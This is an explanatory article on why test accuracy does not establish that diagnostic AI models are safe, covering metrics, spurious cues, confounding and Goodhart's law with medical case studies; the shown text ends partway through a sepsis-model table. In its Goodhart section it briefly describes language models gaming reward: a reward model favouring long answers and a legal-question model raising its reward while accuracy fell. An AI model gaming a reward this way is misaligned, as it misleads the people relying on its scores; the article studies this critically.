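# Why high accuracy scores do not show that a diagnostic AI model is safe

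## What a diagnostic accuracy score measures

A diagnostic AI model takes data about a patient, most often a medical image, and estimates whether the patient has a certain disease. Developers train the model on past cases, then test it on other cases whose diagnoses they already know. The test produces a score, such as the percentage of cases the model classified correctly.

A high accuracy score shows that a model diagnosed most of the test cases correctly. Whether it is also evidence that the model is safe depends on how the model reached those diagnoses. A model can score well by relying on something that merely accompanies the disease in the data, such as a text marker that one hospital prints on its X-rays. It then fails when the marker and the disease no longer occur together, and the patients it misdiagnoses may be those who most needed a correct diagnosis.

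### Training and testing

Each training image has a label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", which comes from either a doctor who examined the image or software that searched the written report. Labels from both sources are sometimes wrong, so Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, ask researchers to call the labels a "reference standard" instead of the usual "ground truth".

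The developers then divide the cases into training, tuning and test sets. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, gives 70%, 20% and 10% as typical shares. A program uses the training set to adjust the model's internal parameters over many rounds so that its outputs move closer to the labels. The developers use the tuning set to compare settings and versions. Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people select by it, begins to matter at this stage. The developers don't use the test set until the end. Throughout, nobody tells the model what pneumonia is. It receives images and labels, and it can use any feature that helps predict the label.

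An internal test uses held-out cases from the same sources as the training data, so the hospitals, scanners and time period are the same. An external test uses cases from a hospital or other source that supplied no training data. Many papers call both "validation". Tejani and colleagues discourage the word because machine-learning researchers also use it for tuning, while doctors may take it to mean that somebody has confirmed the model is correct.

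The model's raw output is usually a number between 0 and 1, and the user needs a threshold to turn it into a yes or a no. A patient who scores 0.6 is flagged if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7.

### The metrics, on 1,000 invented patients

Suppose that a model reads the chest X-rays of 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have pneumonia.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 180 (true positives) | 40 (false positives) | 220 |
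| Model clears the patient | 20 (false negatives) | 760 (true negatives) | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all patients the model classified correctly, (180 + 760) / 1,000, or 94%. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients it flagged, 180 / 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it cleared, 760 / 800, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill, 180 / 220, or 82%. A doctor looking at a flagged X-ray needs this last figure, because the doctor doesn't yet know whether the patient is ill.

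In a clinic where only 20 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, the same model with the same sensitivity flags 18 of them. Its specificity is also unchanged, so it flags 5% of the 980 patients without pneumonia, which makes 49 false alarms. The positive predictive value is 18 / 67, or 27%. Roughly three in four flags are now wrong, although accuracy has risen slightly to 94.9%. A program that cleared every patient would have an even higher accuracy, 98%, with a sensitivity of zero.

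Sensitivity and specificity do not change in this calculation because each uses only one column of the table. In practice, they both stay the same only if the ill patients in the new clinic are ill in the same way as before. If those patients come in earlier in their illness, with fainter signs, sensitivity may drop as well.

The effect also occurs with real products. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, describe a product cleared in Europe and the US for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, on scans made for other reasons. Its sensitivity is 94% and its specificity 95%. In a hospital where 3% of such patients have a clot, 63% of its alarms are false. Studies for regulatory approval commonly include about 50% ill patients to keep the sample small. With that mix, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that about 5% of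 alarms were false.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The 1,000 patients above form 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.90 would mean the model ranks 144,000 of them correctly. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

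The AUC depends only on the rank order of the scores, not on their size. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every estimated risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though a woman at extreme risk of cancer would then fall below any sensible threshold. They disagree with Klontzas and colleagues about using the AUC for rare diseases. Klontzas and colleagues think it can look misleadingly high when healthy cases dominate, and prefer measures that leave out true negatives. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues do not consider it misleading, because it only describes ranking, and they object that true negatives matter in medicine. Neither group thinks that an AUC can establish clinical usefulness.

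### Errors that differ in cost

The model in the table made 60 errors, of which 40 were false alarms and 20 were missed cases. If it had made 20 false alarms and missed 40 cases instead, its accuracy would still be 94%, but twice as many people would have been sent home with untreated pneumonia. Accuracy gives every error the same weight, although medical errors are rarely equally serious. Missing a disease is typically worse than a false alarm, but not always. Klontzas and colleagues note that when a brain tumour is suspected, a false positive can lead to needless brain surgery and do more damage than a false negative.

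Choosing a threshold means weighing the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between extensive and conservative surgery. The usual threshold is 10%. Using it means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one, which treats the benefit of operating extensively on a cancer as nine times the harm of doing so on a benign tumour. The developers consulted clinicians in different countries, who suggested reasonable thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%.

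Among 894 women, 434 of them with cancer, ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91. At the 10% threshold it flagged 414 of the cancers and missed 20, and it flagged 164 benign tumours and cleared 296. Accuracy was 79%. A measure called net benefit takes the costs into account:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Net benefit is TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t), where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients and t is the threshold. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX's net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9), or 0.44. Performing the extensive operation on all 894 women without using a model would have an accuracy of only 49%, but a net benefit of 0.43. ADNEX's 30-point advantage in accuracy therefore corresponds to a gain in net benefit worth about 14 additional true positives per 1,000 women. Higher thresholds give unnecessary surgery more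 weight and change the comparison with operating on everyone, which is why evaluators should decide how to weigh unnecessary surgery against missed cancers before they judge the model.

Accuracy can fall when a model's probabilities improve. ADNEX underestimated the risk in this group, where 23% more cancers occurred than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected its probabilities, sensitivity rose and the measures that reward correct probabilities improved, but accuracy at the 10% threshold got markedly worse.

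### Spurious cues, shortcuts, confounders and slices

The metrics so far measure how often a model is right, but not why. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the source of the term "shortcut learning", defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In a small experiment that illustrates this, a neural network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the experimenters removed the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify the objects by position instead of shape.

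At least three rules fit the original pictures: sorting by shape, sorting by position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. If the test pictures share the layout of the training pictures, no test score can show which rule a model uses. For the same reason, an internal test of a diagnostic model cannot show which rule that model uses.

Suppose that 220 of the 1,000 patients in the table were X-rayed at a specialist lung hospital whose machine prints a text marker in the corner of the image, and that 180 of them had pneumonia. The other 780 were X-rayed at a general clinic that adds no marker, and 20 of them had pneumonia. A model that flagged only the X-rays with a marker, without using any information from the lungs, would match the table's figures of 94% accuracy, 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

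The marker in this example is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but is not evidence of the disease. More formally, the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation between a feature and the label as spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, however strong the correlation is. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue, such as "if the marker is present, diagnose pneumonia". It works only while the cue accompanies the label.

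A confounder is a variable linked to both the image and the label. In the example, it is the hospital, which determines both whether the X-ray carries a marker and which patients come in. Machine-learning papers often use the word for the marker, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends keeping it for the common cause of a correlation. That meaning is more useful here because removing the marker would leave every other difference between the two hospitals in place.

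A slice is a subset of test cases that share a property. The 20 pneumonia patients from the general clinic form one, and the marker-reading model misses all of them, so its sensitivity on that slice is zero even though its overall sensitivity is 90%. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) explains why such failures are easy to overlook. Accuracy, sensitivity and AUC are aggregate metrics, computed over all test cases together, so large slices affect them most. Labels are also coarse. "Lung cancer" covers solid, subsolid, central and peripheral tumours, which can't be examined separately if the dataset records only that one label. The neglected slice may well be the dangerous one, as with collapsed lungs not yet treated with a chest drain.

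### From a score to a claim of safety

People who take a high score as a sign of safety rely on a chain of inferences, usually without writing it down. They infer from the test score that the model detects the disease, then that it will detect the disease in a particular hospital, and then that using it there will not harm patients.

Concluding from the score that a model detects the disease requires assuming that the labels are right and that no rule other than the intended one would have scored as well on the same cases. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, a paper on AI evaluation in general, compares this problem with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which any set of observations fits several descriptions that agree on everything seen so far but differ on the next case. "Detects pneumonia" and "detects X-rays from the lung hospital" are two such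 descriptions. Adding more test cases of the same kind may not distinguish between them.

"It will detect it here" assumes that the local patients, scanners and imaging practices resemble those in the test, or that any differences don't affect the model's accuracy. Such differences often do affect it. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of deep learning models tested on external data. Most did worse on that data, and in almost 25% of the studies the drop exceeded 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Analysis for Pleural Effusion Detection on Thoracic Ultrasound* summarises a study in which a model for finding fluid around the lungs had an AUC of 0.94 on internal data, 0.89 in one external test and 0.77 in another. The invented marker-reading model would do far worse in a hospital that prints no markers, because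 it would clear every patient.

The step to "its use will not harm patients" requires the most assumptions: that the errors do not fall on the patients they would harm most, that the threshold suits the decision, that doctors neither follow the model when it is wrong nor ignore it when it is right, and that an earlier or more certain diagnosis leads to better treatment. Testing a model on stored images leaves most of these assumptions unchecked. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) sorts the published evidence on 173 commercial products on a six-level scale, with diagnostic accuracy at level two and patient outcomes at level five. Of the 421 papers new to the review, 57% addressed accuracy and about 24% addressed any higher level, including studies of whether radiologists read images better with the software.

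Two other reviews looked for studies that measured effects on patients' health. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* covered 20 studies and *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* covered 21, but neither found any that had measured these effects. Research on breast screening is further along, and Antonissen and colleagues name two large trials, MASAI and PRAIM, as higher-level evidence.

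Good evidence for each step separately would still not be enough. Reynolds argues that two well-supported inferences make a supported chain only if the second study starts from what the first established. For example, a sound study might show that a model finds 90% of pneumonias, and a sound trial might show that early antibiotics save the lives of people with pneumonia. But if the 90% are mostly patients in a specialist hospital whose doctors had already begun treatment, the trial tested antibiotics on different patients, and the two results together do not show that the model saves anyone.

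## How Goodhart's law applies to diagnostic accuracy

Goodhart's law applies when developers use an accuracy score to pick a model, because a high score is then weaker evidence that the model detects the disease.

In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the amount of money in the economy to control inflation. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (reposted 2018) that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, he turned this into a general rule that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." for control. He meant it as a throwaway line and had only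 limited evidence for it. The law's familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities.

In diagnostic AI, the regularity is that models with higher test scores tend to detect disease better. People put pressure on this regularity when they use the score to decide which model to keep.

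### An example with one cue and one sign

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. A model can use two features of each image. One is a true sign of the disease, a cloudy patch in the lung, which points to the correct diagnosis in 85% of cases. The other is a spurious cue, a hospital's text marker, which points to the correct diagnosis in 95%. The two are independent given the label, meaning that among patients with the same diagnosis, the sign is right equally often whether or not the cue is right.

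| | Sign right | Sign wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue right | 8,075 | 1,425 | 9,500 |
| Cue wrong | 425 | 75 | 500 |
| Total | 8,500 | 1,500 | 10,000 |

When the cue and the sign agree, following either gives the same diagnosis. They conflict in 1,425 + 425 = 1,850 cases, and the cue is right in 1,425 of those, or 77%. The log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a feature is right, lead to the same result. They are ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94, for the cue and ln(0.85 / 0.15), or 1.73, for the sign. Log-odds from independent features add up, so the cue outweighs the sign in every conflict.

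The most accurate rule therefore always follows the cue. It scores 95%, and it would give the same answers if the lungs were missing from the image. A rule that follows the sign scores 85%, so developers who choose by accuracy reject it.

In a hospital where the marker appears at random, the cue-following rule scores 50% and the rejected rule still scores 85%. The cue-following rule is the better choice only in hospitals where the cue is right more than 85% of the time.

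Real models may also rely partly on a cue. The next table shows models that follow the cue in some cases where it conflicts with the sign, and follow the sign in the others.

| Share of conflicts in which the model follows the cue | Accuracy on the test set | Accuracy where the cue is uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 85% |
| 25% | 87.5% | 76.25% |
| 50% | 90% | 67.5% |
| 75% | 92.5% | 58.75% |
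| 100% | 95% | 50% |

For each percentage point of accuracy the model gains on the test set, it loses 3.5 points where the cue is uninformative. Developers who have only the test set see accuracy rise steadily from 85% to 95%.

Choosing a model by AUC instead of accuracy would help a little. A model that outputs probabilities can still use the sign to adjust its confidence. It would give a 99% chance of pneumonia if both the sign and the cue indicate it, and 77% if only the cue does. Its AUC on the test set is 0.98, so it would still beat a model that uses only the sign, which has an AUC of 0.85. Where the cue is uninformative, the first model's AUC drops to about 0.68, while the sign-only model's stays at 0.85.

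### The four variants

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of a goal, can diverge from that goal. Here the proxy is the test score, and the goal is to detect the disease in future patients.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise. Suppose 100 models all have a true accuracy of 90% and developers compare them on 400 tuning cases. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the models make their errors independently, the best of them will score about 94%. Its score will probably fall back to about 90% on fresh cases, which is why developers keep a separate test set. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional Goodhart doesn't seem to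 be what the original law was about. Regressional Goodhart also describes shortcuts poorly, because fresh cases from the same hospitals carry the same markers and the score doesn't fall.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection leads into a range where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the example, a model can reach any score up to 85% by getting better at reading the lungs, but it can go higher only by using the cue. Even if a study of weaker models found that the better scorers were also better at reading lungs, it would be wrong to assume the same of a model that scores 93%. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses the same four variants, describes this one as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the change in behaviour is sharp.

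Causal Goodhart, as Manheim and Garrabrant define it, requires somebody to intervene. If a team removes the blurred and ambiguous X-rays from its test set, the score rises even though the model hasn't changed. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't improve their learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term more broadly. Its example is a model that grades written answers and has learned to prefer long ones, because informative answers tend to be both long and good. Selecting answers by its grades then produces longer answers that are no better. By this definition, a hospital marker is a causal case, since the hospital accounts for both the marker and the high rate of disease.

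Manheim and Garrabrant would classify the marker differently. They treat an overlooked shared cause as a source of regressional or extremal effects, as long as people only select and do not intervene. They do so because the proxy and the goal are no longer correlated once the shared cause is fixed. For example, the specialist lung hospital described earlier prints a marker on all its X-rays, so the marker can't separate ill patients from healthy ones within that hospital.

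Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. If a regulator cleared every product with a sensitivity above 90%, a vendor could pass by testing its product mainly on patients with advanced, obvious disease. *Building less-flawed metrics* attributes this concern to the social scientist Donald Campbell, who apparently preceded Goodhart and studied how people exploit metrics. Goodhart described a relationship that breaks when the rules change. A model can also learn a shortcut without any exploitation, even when its developers are honest and test it fairly.

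Of the four variants of Goodhart's law, the extremal variant fits shortcuts best, and the shared cause explains why the cue was available to the model. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A larger test set from the same hospitals reduces the noise behind regressional Goodhart, but it does not address a marker that the model uses as a shortcut.

### Where people select by the score

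Selection begins during training. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average error on the training cases. If using the cue lowers that error more than using the sign does, the parameters move towards using the cue. More data of the same kind won't necessarily prevent this. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, prove that a model can have the lowest possible average error over a whole population, and be nearly perfect on it, yet fail in another population where the cue and the label are linked differently. Overfitting is a different problem, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training cases, and a held-out test set can reveal it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) counts overfitting as an instance of the law too.

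The developers then choose among trained models. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) examined the possible drawbacks of this choice. "ID" (in-distribution) data resemble the training data, and "OOD" (out-of-distribution) data differ from them. They used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals used to train models to recognise tumours. They started with ten networks that differed only in their random starting point and retrained the last layer of each ten times, for between one and ten rounds, which gave 1,000 models. They also trained thousands more with a penalty that pushed the models to rely on different features.

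Among models built from the same network, those with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy often had lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. In the wider set of models, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point, then fell as ID accuracy kept rising. The pattern is easy to miss because the ordinarily trained models differed little in ID accuracy, but it appeared for nearly all ten networks. Developers who keep only the model with the highest ID accuracy would discard the models that do best on OOD data.

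Researchers also select when they decide what to publish and which results to compare. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. In 60% of them, researchers tested models on public benchmarks made from medical exam questions. Alaa and colleagues accept that shared benchmarks have driven much of the progress in machine learning. According to *Putting Psychology to the Test*, problems tend to begin when a benchmark becomes the main or only criterion, because researchers may then lose sight of performance on real instances of the task.

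Regulators and hospitals choose last, from models already selected by score. A hospital that buys whichever product reports the highest AUC adds another round of this selection. Hospitals can use other criteria. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, suggests asking what decision a tool would change, how its developers defined the label and who bears the consequences of its errors.

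Regulatory clearance leaves some of these questions unanswered. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* contrasts initial regulatory approval, which is mainly about safety and technical compliance, with endorsement by NICE, the body that advises the health service in England. NICE also wants evidence that a tool is clinically effective and worth its cost.

### Distribution shift, confounding and construct validity

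A critic could accept all of this and still think that Goodhart's law is only a new name for something older.

One candidate is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Yi and colleagues define a type called correlation shift, which fits the example exactly. The link between the cue and the diagnosis changes, but the share of ill patients and the range of images for any given combination of diagnosis and cue stay the same. Yi and colleagues also prove that a model keeps the same error rate under every such shift if, among patients with the same diagnosis, its output doesn't depend on the cue. The sign-following rule meets this condition, so it scores 85% in both places.

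Another candidate is confounding, which accounts for the link itself. The confounder is again the hospital.

The critic might also say that the test has poor construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is meant to measure. Alaa and colleagues borrow this idea from psychology and illustrate it with depression questionnaires. A questionnaire that asked mostly about sleep and appetite might predict some outcomes of depression, but it would measure depression poorly because it neglected low mood. A pneumonia test has a similar fault if a model can score 95% on it by reading markers.

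The critic is right that these descriptions apply, but they would apply equally well if nobody had chosen a model by its score. Distribution shift explains why the cue-following rule drops to 50% accuracy in the new hospital, but not why the developers used that rule there. They had another rule that would have kept its 85% accuracy, and they passed it over because they chose by score.

Selection also makes construct validity harder to judge, because a test can be valid for comparing some models and misleading for others. If the developers cropped the marker out of every image, the score would rank the models by how well they read lungs. But the same score ranks the five models in the second table in exactly the wrong order for a hospital where the marker is uninformative.

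Goodhart's law therefore also predicts that selecting harder on the score can widen the gap between the score and the goal. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect in models trained to tell blond hair from other hair in photographs of celebrities. Few of the blond people in the training photographs were men. The researchers gave rare groups extra weight during training and tried networks of increasing size. Larger networks made fewer errors on average, so anyone choosing a size by average accuracy would have picked a large one. But on the group where each network did worst, the error rate rose from about 26% for the smallest network to over 60% for the large ones.

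In a simulation, Sagawa and colleagues then replaced the spurious feature with noise, and the larger models performed best on the worst group as well. This is good evidence that the spurious feature, not size alone, caused the damage. The result depends on the extra weighting. With ordinary training, models of every size did badly on the worst group.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a language model on legal questions with a reward for surface features of its answers. As they let training move the model further from its starting point, its average reward rose and its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell. A separate measure they designed to detect reliance on surface features also failed, because it shared features with the reward. Supplementary tests of diagnostic models could similarly lose their value if developers began using them to select models.

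### When the score and the goal rise together

Selecting by a score often works. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines when it does. The paper treats the score as the goal plus a discrepancy and calculates what happens to the goal as the required score rises. In the benign case, the goal keeps rising, even though the score becomes less and less useful for identifying the best of the top scorers. In the weak case, the goal stays below a limit that is lower than its maximum, and in the strong case, it falls towards its minimum.

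If the goal and the discrepancy both follow a normal distribution and the goal varies more, the result is benign. For very high required scores m, the average value of the goal is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy and c their covariance. If a is twice b and c is zero, each extra point of score brings two thirds of a point of the goal on average. People who select by such a score overestimate what they are getting, but they do better by selecting harder.

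The strong case appears in an example that meets two conditions. Extreme discrepancies are far more common than extreme values of the goal, and large discrepancies tend to occur with small values of the goal. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so results about ever higher scores don't apply directly to diagnosis. But the second condition has a counterpart in the second table, where the models score higher on the test set by following the cue more often, and lose the ability to diagnose without it.

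On real datasets, models that are more accurate on familiar data, meaning data like their training data, are often more accurate on unfamiliar data too. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found a strong correlation between the two, and *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) found that accuracy was the best predictor of performance on unfamiliar data among the measures available from familiar data. Even on Camelyon17, *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) found that larger models tended to do better on unfamiliar images, although all the models scored above 90% and were hard to tell apart.

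Teney and colleagues think that studies of this kind can miss the opposite pattern because of the models they sample. When the team plotted only their ordinary models trained for ten rounds, with all ten starting networks on one graph, the decline disappeared. They found declines to varying degrees in four of five further datasets, but they say it is hard to estimate how common the problem is. The trade-off is also not fixed, since the best published models for Camelyon17, whose developers built in additional knowledge about the task, beat all of the team's models on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

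Developers who have only an internal test can't tell whether a rise in accuracy from 88% to 90% means that the model has become better at reading lungs or that it follows the marker more often.

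## Where spurious cues come from and why models learn them

Most spurious cues are traces of ordinary medical work. By the time a patient's X-ray or record becomes training data, clinicians have usually examined the patient, chosen a machine, ordered tests and perhaps begun treatment. These choices depend on how ill the patient seems, so their traces in the data can help a model predict the label.

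### Marks made by clinicians

Doctors often mark the skin around a suspicious mole with violet dye before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether these marks affect a neural network for recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The network already had European approval as a medical device. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without a mark, using a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. They also cropped the marks out of the pictures.

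| Pictures | Sensitivity | Specificity | Benign moles flagged, out of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

The same lesions appear in every row, so differences in the disease can't explain the results. The marks raised the network's melanoma scores, and it flagged 41 more benign moles than before.

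The AUC hardly reflects this. Because the marks raised the scores of both benign moles and melanomas, most pairs kept their order even though many benign moles crossed the threshold. The ranking would probably be less accurate in a clinic where doctors mark only some lesions, since a marked benign mole could then score higher than an unmarked melanoma.

The researchers suggest that marks may have been more common in the training pictures of melanomas than in those of benign moles. The network did not depend entirely on the marks, since it still found 22 of the 23 unmarked melanomas. It also did better on the cropped pictures than on the unmarked ones. Cropping may have helped by removing other distracting features or by making the lesion fill more of the picture.

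### Equipment and workflow

Hospitals don't assign patients to X-ray machines at random. Someone who has had a bad fall goes to the emergency department, while someone with a chronic ache may go to an outpatient clinic that has a different machine. Knowing which machine took an X-ray can therefore help predict whether the patient has a fracture.

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, measured how much a model can gain from such differences. They used about 23,600 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, 3% of which came from patients with a fracture. They trained one model to predict fractures from the images and 19 others to predict other facts, such as the patient's age, the type of scanner and whether the doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority. All 20 models did better than chance.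 The AUC was 0.78 for fractures, 0.79 for priority orders and 1.00 for the type of scanner.

A model that can detect the scanner doesn't necessarily use it to predict fractures. To test whether the fracture model did, the team paired each X-ray that showed a fracture with one from a similar patient that didn't. The model's AUC was 0.77 when they picked the X-rays without fractures at random, and 0.76 when they matched patients on age and sex. It fell to 0.67 when they also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls. When they added the scanner, the department, the priority of the order and other details of the hospital's workflow, it fell to 0.52, about the same as guessing.

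The model therefore predicted fractures mainly from who the patients were and how the hospital had handled them. A separate model that used only the workflow details reached an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

The team built this simplified model to study confounding, not to compete with the best fracture detectors. It received small images of 299 by 299 pixels, and only 572 of its 17,587 training images had a fracture label. Software had inferred those labels from doctors' notes. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching on the results of a stronger hip fracture model, developed in Adelaide by William Gale and others. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching.

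A model can therefore learn to detect fractures without depending on these cues. The Adelaide team had about twice as many training images, a fracture rate of 12% and labels partly checked by hand. They also used one network to find the hip joint and crop the image around it, then passed the cropped image to a second network at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Any of these differences might explain the better result. The Adelaide data also included fewer variables, so the matching was less thorough.

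Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes a later experiment in which Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, though the images offer no sensible basis for either prediction. They had over 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, all from a large American osteoarthritis study. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUCs as 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

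The researchers attribute these results to confounders such as the X-ray equipment and the clinic. The networks could also predict the year an X-ray was taken. When the researchers tried to remove one source of information, the networks used another. Hill says a network prevented from learning one such element will "instead learn another it previously ignored".

The AUCs are modest, and some of the signal may have come from patients' bodies rather than the equipment. Badgeley and colleagues could predict sex, age and body mass index from hip X-rays, and drinking habits plausibly vary with all three. Hill and his co-authors also caution that a network's ability to detect a variable shows only that a shortcut is possible, because a network trained for another task may not use that variable.

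The same caution applies to newer models. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) used 13 detection methods to look for traces of patients' sex, age and race in the internal representations that seven image models produced from chest X-rays. Six to eight of the methods detected sex in each model. But three of the 13 also gave positive results on artificial data that contained no such information. Of the other ten, three to five detected sex in each model.

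### Treatments that change the outcome

In the examples so far, the cue had little or no medical meaning. A medically important fact can also mislead a model if doctors have already acted on it.

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one of the project's systems learned a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

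Suppose that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, but only 6% of those with asthma do, because they receive intensive care. Suppose also that 25% of the patients with asthma would die if they were sent home. A model trained on these records correctly learns the 6% figure, and a test on other patients from the same hospitals confirms it because those with asthma also received intensive care. If a hospital then uses the prediction to send patients with asthma home, they lose the care that kept their death rate at 6%.

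The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients. They had found the asthma rule only because a different, less accurate system expressed its predictions as readable rules, and they assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct for asthma, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. For example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, because pregnant women also receive aggressive treatment.

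About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients. They used a model that adds up separate terms, each of which a doctor can inspect as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above logistic regression's 0.843. It had learned the asthma pattern too, and it predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Nobody on the original project had noticed those last two patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early or aggressive treatment explains them as well.

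With a model of this kind, an expert can set the asthma term to zero or make it raise the predicted risk. The data can't show how much to raise it, because few patients with asthma went without intensive treatment, and withholding treatment to find out would usually be unethical. The correction also wouldn't raise the model's score on the old records. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) points out that a model gains accuracy on the test set by predicting these patterns.

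### Clinicians' own suspicion

Medical records also show what clinicians think is wrong. A doctor who suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, orders blood tests and antibiotics. A model can use those orders to predict sepsis, but by then the doctor already suspects it.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem in the Epic sepsis model, one of the most widely used in American hospitals. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, developed the model, which calculates a risk score from the patient's record every 20 minutes. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of six or more triggers an alert. The study covered 77,582 hospital stays, and patients developed sepsis in 4.9% of them.

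The team took each patient's highest score and varied the period over which they looked for it. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
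| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
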